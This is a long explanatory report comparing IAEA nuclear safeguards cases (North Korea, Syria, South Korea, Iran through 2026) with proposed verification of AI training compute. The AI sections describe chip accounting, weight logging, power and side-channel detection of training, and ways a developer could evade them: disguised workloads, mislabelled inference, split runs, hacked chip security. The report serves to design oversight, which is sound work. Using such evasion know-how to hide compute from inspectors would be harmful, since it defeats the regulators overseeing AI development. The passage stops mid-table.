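On 7 September 2026 Grossi said that the Additional Protocol would be the "ideal setup", but that Saudi Arabia was preparing to give the agency powers beyond the country's basic obligations. The powers would cover enrichment, reprocessing and conversion (the chemical step that prepares uranium for enrichment), and he said that for these activities they would be "very, very similar" to those in a protocol. The agency and Saudi Arabia still had to settle the details, and the agreement would then go to the Board.

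Such an arrangement could give inspectors a close view of the most sensitive plants Saudi Arabia declares. It might also encourage other governments to negotiate which powers to accept instead of accepting the whole protocol, a choice the model text does not give states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Grossi did not say whether inspectors could take samples at places Saudi Arabia had not declared.

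## What has the system caught, what has it missed, and what happens when inspectors are kept out?

Safeguards have been tested only a few times by a government determined to hide something. Each time, someone had to notice the undeclared work, inspectors had to reach it, and other governments had to make the state explain itself or stop. Inspectors have been good at exposing false declarations at sites they could enter, but much worse at finding sites nobody had told them about. Once a government shuts them out, they depend on the IAEA's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council to act. Nobody can count the governments that chose not to cheat because they expected to be caught, so the known cases show more of the system's failures than its successes.

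### North Korea: the samples that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. A month later it declared its nuclear material, including about 90 grams of plutonium. It said its scientists had separated this plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Inspectors at Yongbyon wiped the equipment with cloths and took samples of the plutonium and the waste.

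Laboratories can tell when someone separated plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, and it then builds up again at a known rate. After *t* years, the share of the plutonium-241 that has decayed is:

1 − 2<sup>−*t*/14.3</sup>

About 4.7% of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three, so the ratio of the two can show when plutonium was separated. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every sample should have had the same age. The samples had at least three different ages, which pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the waste did not match the declared plutonium either, so there had to be other plutonium.

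The analysis proved the declaration false within months, but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Waste from the earlier operations might have shown how much there was. American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores near Yongbyon that North Korea had tried to disguise. The first clue came largely from the inspectors' samples, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists partly credits American information.

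In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two places. North Korea called them military sites and refused. The Board backed the request, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

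North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant while inspectors monitored the shutdown. The deal put off the question of the earlier plutonium. The deal collapsed in 2002, and that December North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it left the treaty, claiming it had only one day's notice left to serve. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

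Detection worked well in North Korea, but access and enforcement failed. The 1994 deal kept the plutonium plants idle for eight years because American negotiators offered fuel oil and new reactors in return. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal official, told NK News that North Korea is unlikely to invite inspectors back on its own initiative but might accept them as part of a package deal.

### A power the agency hardly ever uses

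INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), sets out the rules on special inspections in paragraphs 73 and 77. The agency may make a special inspection to check a state's report of a possible loss of nuclear material. It may also make one if it considers the state's information, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for the agency to do its job. It does not have to accuse the state of diverting anything.

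The state and the agency must first consult "forthwith". Inspectors may then visit places beyond the usual strategic points, but only "in agreement with the State". If the state does not agree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, and in urgent cases the Board can use paragraph 18 to demand immediate access. A state that still refuses is defying the Board, but it can still physically keep inspectors out.

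The agency has used this power only twice. One case was the request that North Korea refused. The other was in 1992, when Romania's new government invited inspectors to look into plutonium experiments that scientists had carried out under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the invitation came in May and the Director General reported the results in September, without much publicity.

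The Carnegie Endowment (2009), a think tank, argued that North Korea's refusal made the agency hesitant to request another special inspection, even where it had good reason. The hesitation is understandable, because a request sounds like an accusation, and if the state refuses, the Board must either escalate or back down in public. In states with an Additional Protocol, inspectors can instead ask for complementary access without a confrontation. Syria has no protocol, so it was the obvious place to request a special inspection.

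### Syria: nineteen years to an answer

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir al-Zor in eastern Syria that intelligence agencies knew about but IAEA inspectors had never heard of. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, more than seven months after the raid. Schulte, then the American ambassador to the IAEA, summarised the evidence for its Board that June. The IAEA's Director General complained that governments with such information should bring it to the agency.

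The government of Bashar al-Assad denied that the building was a reactor. It turned down the agency's first request to visit, allowed one visit in June 2008, and then refused to let inspectors return. Syrian workers had levelled the ruins and put up a new building before the visit, but the inspectors' samples still contained uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared.

Olli Heinonen had just stepped down as head of the IAEA's safeguards department when he argued, in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010), that the agency's reluctance to request one was damaging its authority. The Mail & Guardian reported that diplomats expected the agency to hold back because it did not want another crisis while tension with Iran was rising. The agency never requested a special inspection. In June 2011 the Board still found Syria in non-compliance and reported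 it to the Security Council, which took no action.

Little changed until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In a letter of 17 July 2026, the new government told the IAEA about a store of nuclear material left by the old one (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, much of it in fuel rods. At Deir al-Zor, excavators uncovered cooling equipment that the agency judged consistent with a reactor (Associated Press 2026, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). Director General Rafael Grossi said the reactor had been nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons (Zappei 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*).

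On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board closed the Syrian case without objection. Syria's new authorities had helped resolve every outstanding question, according to *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026).

In 2011 the agency called the building "very likely" a reactor, and the excavation later supported that. But inspectors learned where the uranium was, more than seven significant quantities of it, only because a new government told them. Syria would probably have refused a special inspection in 2008, and Russia and China might still have blocked action in the Security Council. Requesting one would at least have put the refusal on record three years earlier and forced Syria to defend it while more of the evidence was still in the ground.

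### South Korea: small experiments and a quiet ending

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, when its first full declaration was due, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made about 0.2 grams, enriched to an average of about 10%. The government also admitted that researchers had separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982.

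Inspectors already had a clue about the plutonium because samples from a research reactor site in Seoul had contained traces of it in the late 1990s. They learned of the laser work from South Korea's own report. They then visited the laboratories, took samples and checked the scientists' account.

In November 2004 the Board expressed serious concern, but did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. The quantities were tiny. The enriched uranium contained about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. South Korea had also co-operated, and there was no sign that the experiments had continued. The agency first drew its broader conclusion for South Korea in 2008.

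The Additional Protocol worked as intended, because it required South Korea to describe research it had kept quiet about. South Korea had also failed to report nuclear material, and critics saw favouritism because the Board was then pressing Iran over similar failures. Iran had hidden far more for far longer, which explains much of the difference in treatment. Still, the case shows that the Board has considerable freedom to decide whether to call a breach "non-compliance".

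### Who noticed first?

Iraq's hidden nuclear programme came to light only after the country's defeat in 1991. Iran's became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Some intelligence agencies probably knew about the plant already. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents, which helped inspectors identify some of the undeclared sites where they later found uranium particles.

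Inspectors found the first clue to undeclared work mainly where they already had access, at Yongbyon and in Seoul. They usually needed a tip to find sites they did not know existed. This is roughly what to expect from a system that relies on states' declarations, and it is why the agency now buys so many satellite images.

Someone whom other governments trust still has to check a tip, because the people who supply it often want a particular result. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and Britain invaded that month, and their own search teams later found that the inspectors had been right.

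### Iran from 2021 to the strikes

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extra inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost complementary access. It also stopped following modified Code 3.1 that day, the 1992 rule that requires early submission of designs for new plants. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot drop this rule without the agency's agreement.

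The agency continued routine inspections of declared plants even after Iran barred several experienced inspectors in 2023, so it could still measure Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium. But it could not resolve its questions about undeclared sites, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

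That same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. The agency assessed that the attacks affected an unfinished reactor and seven declared plants that held nuclear material. By the end of the month, it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

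The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the stock at the start of the attacks at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%. Uranium at 60% has already had nearly all of the work needed to reach the roughly 90% that bomb designers prefer. In significant quantities, it comes to:

440.9 kg × 0.60 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium about once a month. After the strikes it could not check this material, so it lost continuity of knowledge and can no longer say where the uranium is or what condition it is in.

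### From the suspension to the November 2026 Board meeting

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the IAEA. Inspectors returned in late August, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo, under which Iran would report on the bombed plants and inspectors would resume work elsewhere. Iran never sent the report, and none of the 11 inspections it counted between late August and early November took place at a bombed plant.

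The Security Council's earlier sanctions on Iran took effect again that September. On 20 November the Board demanded full access, and Iran responded by ending the Cairo agreement, according to Particle News' *Iran Rejects IAEA Demands, Ends Cairo Deal After Board Resolution*.

A new war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again. On 10 June the Board repeated its demand for access but made no referral, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). A week later the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi said inspections would go ahead and the two sides were working out the arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The fighting resumed within weeks, and the inspectors did not enter the bombed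 plants.

On 9 September 2026, the day it closed Syria's case, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight states abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi urged Iran to give the agency access without further delay. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

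By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the new Isfahan plant. It still did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

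### Is Iran refusing, or unable?

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. In a joint statement to the IAEA's Board, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they argued that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They acknowledged that the war had affected inspections, but the agency had repeatedly said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out, and that they could return at short notice. The four governments also said that the Statute had required a referral since June 2025, and that the Board had waited over a year to give Iran more time.

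Iran's ambassador, Najafi, gave the opposite account on the day of the vote. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), he said that safe access was "materially impossible" while attacks and threats continued, and that the agency had acknowledged the danger by withdrawing its own inspectors. He relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover events that make a treaty impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstances. He accused the United States of breaking the June memorandum, and pointed out that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material in Iran. In November he added that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

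Iran's argument is strongest for the bombed plants during the fighting. No inspector could have entered them safely then, and one of the governments demanding access had done some of the bombing. The strikes also ended the agency's measurements of a stock it had almost completely verified.

The argument is much weaker for reporting than for inspections. Iran could tell the agency where the Isfahan plant is, or report what happened to its uranium, without letting anyone near a damaged building. It may fear that such a report would leak and give its enemies a list of targets, which is reasonable because confidential reports on Iran have often reached journalists. But Najafi also said that Iran had never suspended its obligations, which is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law. Article 61 excuses a state from a temporarily impossible duty only while it remains impossible.

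Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can report a state without proof of diversion, so his point about diversion does not settle the matter either.

### Where the Board's power ends

If a state ignores an urgent demand for access, the Board can invoke paragraph 19 and the measures in Article XII.C of the Statute, which include reporting the state to the Security Council. The Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it and must consider how much assurance past inspections have provided.

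Article XII.C appears to require the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, and the four Western governments read it that way. In practice, the Board has treated the timing of the report as a political choice. It waited 15 months between the finding and the report in Iran's latest case, but did both on the same day for North Korea. It can also avoid the question by not making a finding, as it did with South Korea.

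After a referral, everything depends on the Council:

| State | Board's report | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | Asked it to stay in the treaty and honour its safeguards agreement; imposed sanctions only after the nuclear test of 2006 |
| Iran | February 2006 | Ordered it to halt enrichment and, when it refused, imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | June 2011 | Took no action |
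| Iran | September 2026 | Met in October; Russia and China opposed the referral |

The sanctions imposed from 2006 onward probably helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal, which gave inspectors their widest access there. But Iran kept adding centrifuges while the sanctions were in force, and that access ended a few years after the United States left the deal. Pressure worked best when Iran also had something to gain by co-operating.

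The treaty's withdrawal clause limits the Board further. A state facing referral can leave the treaty, which also ends its comprehensive safeguards agreement. North Korea has done this, and the Security Council has never reversed its withdrawal.

### What inspectors can deliver on their own

Even without enforcement, inspectors can establish facts that governments would otherwise argue about. They showed that North Korea's declaration was false and that South Korea's experiments were small. They can also clear a state of a false accusation, although this did not prevent the 2003 Iraq war.

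Inspectors can also give early warning. When a state stops sending accounts or closes a plant to inspectors, other governments learn about it within weeks and can decide what to do. This works only if the refusal stands out against a record of normal inspections, as it did in Iran. Syria's hidden reactor had no such record, so inspectors could give no warning before it was bombed.

Inspectors cannot keep their knowledge of a country's nuclear material current without access. In June 2025 the IAEA could account for Iran's most highly enriched uranium almost to the kilogram. By November 2026 it could not say where any of that uranium was, and neither the Board's resolutions nor the referral had got inspectors into the places where it might be.

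## What could inspectors count in AI training compute?

Computing leaves no material like Iran's uranium for inspectors to weigh, so they have to count something else and work out the amount of computing from that.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the inputs to AI training that inspectors could count. Electricity and water have many other uses, so accounting for them would mean examining activities unrelated to AI. Training data and algorithms take up so little space that a company could easily hide them. High-end AI chips have few other uses, and a large training run needs thousands of them, usually in a data centre.

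### Chips, chip-hours and operations

A chip is the closest equivalent to a fuel assembly because it is a physical object with a serial number. A chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour, measures computing work over time, and cloud companies already bill customers by it. But the rules usually limit the number of operations, measured in FLOP.

Inspectors can see chips and measure how many hours they run, but they have to infer how many operations the chips perform. A chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical top speed that it achieves, can range from below 1% to about 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. Utilisation depends on the type of work, the hardware and the skill of the engineers.

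China already keeps national accounts of its computing capacity. Operators report every quarter, random field inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities inspect electricity and traffic meters, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Officials convert every type of chip to a theoretical peak speed and add up the results. The total measures how much computing power a region has, but not how it was used.

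### A balance for one data centre

An account of use needs something like the nuclear material balance:

Available compute = declared training + declared inference + idle time + unexplained remainder

Inspectors could count chip-hours, with separate entries for training and for inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. A company that also uses its chips for other work, such as climate modelling, would need another entry. Any chip-hours left unexplained would correspond to "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting. Unlike a nuclear account, this one would have no opening or closing stock, because nobody can save an unused chip-hour for the next quarter.

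Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and reports on a period of 90 days, or 2,160 hours:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 2,160 hours) | 216 million |
| Declared training | − 125 million |
| Declared inference | − 65 million |
| Idle time, including repairs | − 20 million |
| Unexplained remainder | 6 million |

To judge the 6 million, inspectors have to convert chip-hours to operations. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and all of them run at 40% utilisation for the whole period, the total is:

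100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.40 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

An uncertainty of 10% in that total is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so three training runs of that size could fit within the error. Inspectors had the same problem with plutonium at the large reprocessing plant. To rule out even one such training run, they would have to know the compute total to within about 3%.

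In this example the remainder is slightly under 3% of the available hours. That is 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation, just below the threshold, but 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 50%, just above it. The company could also use the remainder every quarter and build up a larger run over time, like the thief who took 5 kg of plutonium a month.

The declared work is uncertain too. Suppose a developer declares that the 125 million hours of training produced one model, using 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which fits a utilisation of 40%. If good engineers could have reached 50%, the same run would have needed only 100 million hours. The other 25 million could be honest inefficiency or a hidden second run of 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

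Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the declared work ran efficiently and treat any hours beyond that as unexplained. This would stop cheats from passing off undeclared work as inefficiency, but it would also put honest, less skilled companies under suspicion. Inspectors could help those companies become more efficient, perhaps for a fee, but the proposal acknowledges that this would transfer technology, which a rival government might not welcome.

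### Counting the chips

Counting chips gives much better results. Using the sampling method they apply to cans of plutonium, inspectors would need about 230 random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 1,000 of the 100,000 were gone. At 40% utilisation, those 1,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a small team could probably detect the loss long before the missing chips had trained a regulated model. If only 100 chips were missing, inspectors would need almost 2,300 checks for the same chance.

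The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a missing chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Inspectors would therefore need to switch the equipment on and, ideally, check each chip's identity using a cryptographic key built into it.

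Inspectors could also ask owners to send them chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. This should not disrupt a data centre much, because data centres already replace faulty chips. Staff at one American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of a group of 1,056 chips each year because of faults.

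These checks need a complete list of chips to sample from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes building the list by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow, so there are few places to watch. Once inspectors had located the chips, cameras could show whether any left the building.

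Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, a quick one means the chip is nearby. Nvidia is developing such a system. However, someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use it to reply from somewhere else, and the method does not work while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse.

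Older chips are a larger gap, because companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023 and governments may not be able to find them all. Environmental sampling would not help inspectors find them, because chips are not radioactive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists this among the limits of comparing compute with uranium.

### Nothing left to weigh

Nobody can measure last March's computation again, so inspectors need evidence that the chips or the company saved at the time.

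*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early, detailed proposal for creating such evidence. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy those weights to storage and record a hash, a short code that will no longer match the copy if anyone alters it. The company would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

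An inspector would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the company which training run produced each one. The two sides would then re-run parts of the training transcript on secure computers to check that it led to the saved weights. A company could not easily invent an innocent transcript that produced exactly the same weights, but Shavit left open the problem of how to design a reliable test.

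Inspectors would need to check relatively few chips. By Shavit's figures, a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, completed in 30 days, would occupy some 3,800 H100 chips at full speed. If each chip saved its weights every ten days on average, about 95% of them would hold evidence of the run by the end. In a company with 100,000 chips, that is roughly 3.6% of the total, so checking 62 chips at random would give a 90% chance of finding one with evidence. Over a year, that comes to about 770 checks.

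Shavit assumed a worldwide total of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that 232,000 checks a year would be needed. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would grow with the world's stock of chips.

The estimate covers only runs that reach about twice the permitted amount of compute, because weights saved before a run passes the limit don't show a violation. It also requires every chip to run the logging software, but Shavit expected that some chips doing other kinds of work would have to be exempt, and a company could try to train a model on those. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that a capable government could probably hack the security features in existing chips, which would let it switch off the logging.

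Inspectors would have to check declared inference as well, since a company could exaggerate it to cover hidden training. The amount of computing is easy to estimate:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The active parameters are the weights a model uses to process each token, a short piece of text. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to process 100 trillion tokens. If the company declared that model but served one with half as many active parameters, it could hide about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of other computation.

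Re-running a sample of the answers could expose this, because a smaller model would give different ones. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that re-running each day's sample would take about three ordinary server processors, or around 275 under pessimistic assumptions. For the re-runs, the company would have to store some of its users' questions, which could include medical data or state secrets.

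### Telling training from inference

The same chips can serve users during the day and train a new model at night, so a company could report the right number of chip-hours but misstate what they were used for. In 2026, several researchers tested whether a chip's physical behaviour reveals that it is being used for training.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. A classifier distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the weights, which never happens during inference.

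In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used readings from the chip's own sensors. They tested 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and reached about 98% accuracy overall. Detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also missed many runs that mixed a light form of training with other work, until they added a second test to detect each weight update.

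Both classifiers had to learn what training looks like, so they might miss training disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. This caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

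The system's weak point was its reliance on recordings of permitted work to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings, the system stopped detecting one kind of hidden run. It also raised no false alarms, so an inspector would have had no sign of the problem. Inspectors would have to control what the chips were doing during the recording, which is much harder than attaching a probe. The experiment also used a small model on a single chip, while a large run uses thousands of chips.

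Power meters on whole buildings would be easier to install. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern in a simulated data centre. They detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

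The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. A company would have to find those extra chip-hours, which would make it harder to keep the unexplained remainder small.

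Better ways to tell training a model from running it may not be enough if the two become more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules, as developers improve models after the main training run and let them compute for longer before answering. Inspectors could instead count all large uses of compute, whatever the company calls them, as Baker and colleagues propose. Mislabeling a use would then not change the total, but inspectors would have to examine much more of a company's ordinary business.

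### How much a power meter can miss

A meter that can detect training does not necessarily show how much of it took place. Electricity use does not directly give the total number of operations, because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from how precisely the chip stored its numbers.

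A company could exploit this gap by declaring work that could plausibly need a lot of energy, doing it with as little energy as possible, and using the rest for hidden work. The total on the meter would still be believable.

The researchers calculated how much hidden work a power reading could fail to rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed on the declared type of work. In the worst case, the upper limit was 1.16. It exceeds 1 because hidden work in a less precise number format can run twice as fast. A real cheat might not reach this limit, but they constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 if inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions.

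Even the best of these figures, 0.059, would mean a large error for the imaginary company. At full speed its chips could perform 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, and 0.059 of that is 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than four times the EU threshold. It is less than half of 10<sup>26</sup>, the level above which a US executive order temporarily required companies to report. The same instruments might therefore be adequate for checking the US rule but useless for the EU one. The error figures come from individual chips of an older type, so they give only a rough idea of the error in a modern data centre.

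### Work spread over many sites

If a rule exempted small data centres, a company could also evade it by dividing a training run among several of them. Ten sites with 400 chips each could together reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 72 days at 40% utilisation, although slow connections between the sites would probably reduce their efficiency.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips instead of buildings, partly because a company gains nothing by scattering its chips if inspectors add up everything it owns. Several companies could still pool their hardware, perhaps on a government's orders, so Shavit suggested treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner. This requires many more checks and works best for the largest training runs.

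Another remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's text answers require very little. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cables, but would not need to see the company's code. The limit would have to be looser for services that produce video, and developers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

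### What inspectors could use now

Much of this technology does not exist yet, or has worked only in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for this. If chips cannot securely report their location, inspectors can visit, count them and install cameras. If power readings are ambiguous, a company can let inspectors see its code for a limited time. These measures are more intrusive, which may matter more to an AI developer than to a reactor operator, because a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original.

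Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the IAEA. They divide the job into four questions. Did the declared work really happen, did it follow the rules, did the declared chips do anything else, and are there undeclared chips? They describe six largely separate ways to answer them:

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What each chip did | A capable state may be able to hack them |
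| Taps on the network | Whether data moving between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all chip use | The analysis needs secure computers and unsolved methods |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden projects or false declarations | Staff may be loyal, or know too little |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people and records | Some people lie well |
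| National intelligence | Secret data centres and purchases | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The last three layers need little new technology and could start first. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. But employees would find it hard to quantify what they had seen, so their evidence could prompt an investigation without establishing whether the compute accounts balance. The layers also fail in different ways, so a company that evaded detection by the power meters would still have to keep its engineers quiet.

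In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compared 24 of the agency's existing methods with possible AI versions, considering how difficult each would be technically and politically and how soon it could be introduced. She rated a public database of open-source information high. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and it would collect company announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records, much as an IAEA system gathers nuclear news twice a day for analysts to review. She rated voluntary reporting by developers medium, because it depends on their goodwill.

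Krawec rated full hardware inventories low because no international body has the power to demand them, even though they are the closest match to the nuclear accounts. China's quarterly reports suggest that a national government could collect something similar much sooner. Her ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much it would prove. A news database might reveal an undeclared data centre, but it could not show what happened to 6 million chip-hours.

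### When the same total buys more

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now, but the capability that a FLOP total represents changes as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement to limit compute could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and give others time to prepare defences before developers can reproduce the same abilities with little compute.

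Even an exact total of training compute would not show what a model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but have no equivalent for AI capabilities. Regulators can still use compute to decide which models to test, as long as the developer has not released the weights. After a release, anyone can copy the weights, and counting chips at the original data centre would no longer show who has the model.

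Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but this would make the accounting harder. If developers learned to train the same model with half the compute, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to fall to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to cover it. The largest acceptable error at the imaginary company would then shrink from about 3% to 1.6%, and inspectors might need a better way to measure what its chips had done.

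## Which rules on inspectors and access would work in data centres?

Better measurements help only if inspectors can enter the data centre, and their rights there depend on who sent them. A government can order a company to admit inspectors under national law, but an international body like the IAEA needs a state's agreement before it can inspect that state. A safeguards rule that works in one case may therefore fail in the other.

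### Who may refuse an inspector?

Unlike a state, a company has no sovereignty to protect. In some countries it can require inspectors to get a warrant, but a court then decides whether they may enter. Restaurants do not choose their food inspectors, and AI companies have no better claim to choose theirs.

A company may still have a good reason to object to a particular inspector. Few people understand large training runs, and many who do have worked for a company that carries them out. An inspector who recently left an AI company may be lenient with it, or may return there with a competitor's methods. Barring everyone with such a history would leave few people to do the work. The law could instead let the company object with reasons and give the regulator a few days to decide, while another inspector carries out the visit on schedule. It could also stop inspectors from joining any AI developer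 for a year or two after they leave the inspectorate, though they would probably expect higher pay for this.

States would probably insist on a veto. American law already keeps some nationalities out of nuclear inspections, and neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's former intelligence officers to a data centre. The veto could take at least three forms:

| Rule | How it works | Effect on a small pool of experts |
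|---|---|---|
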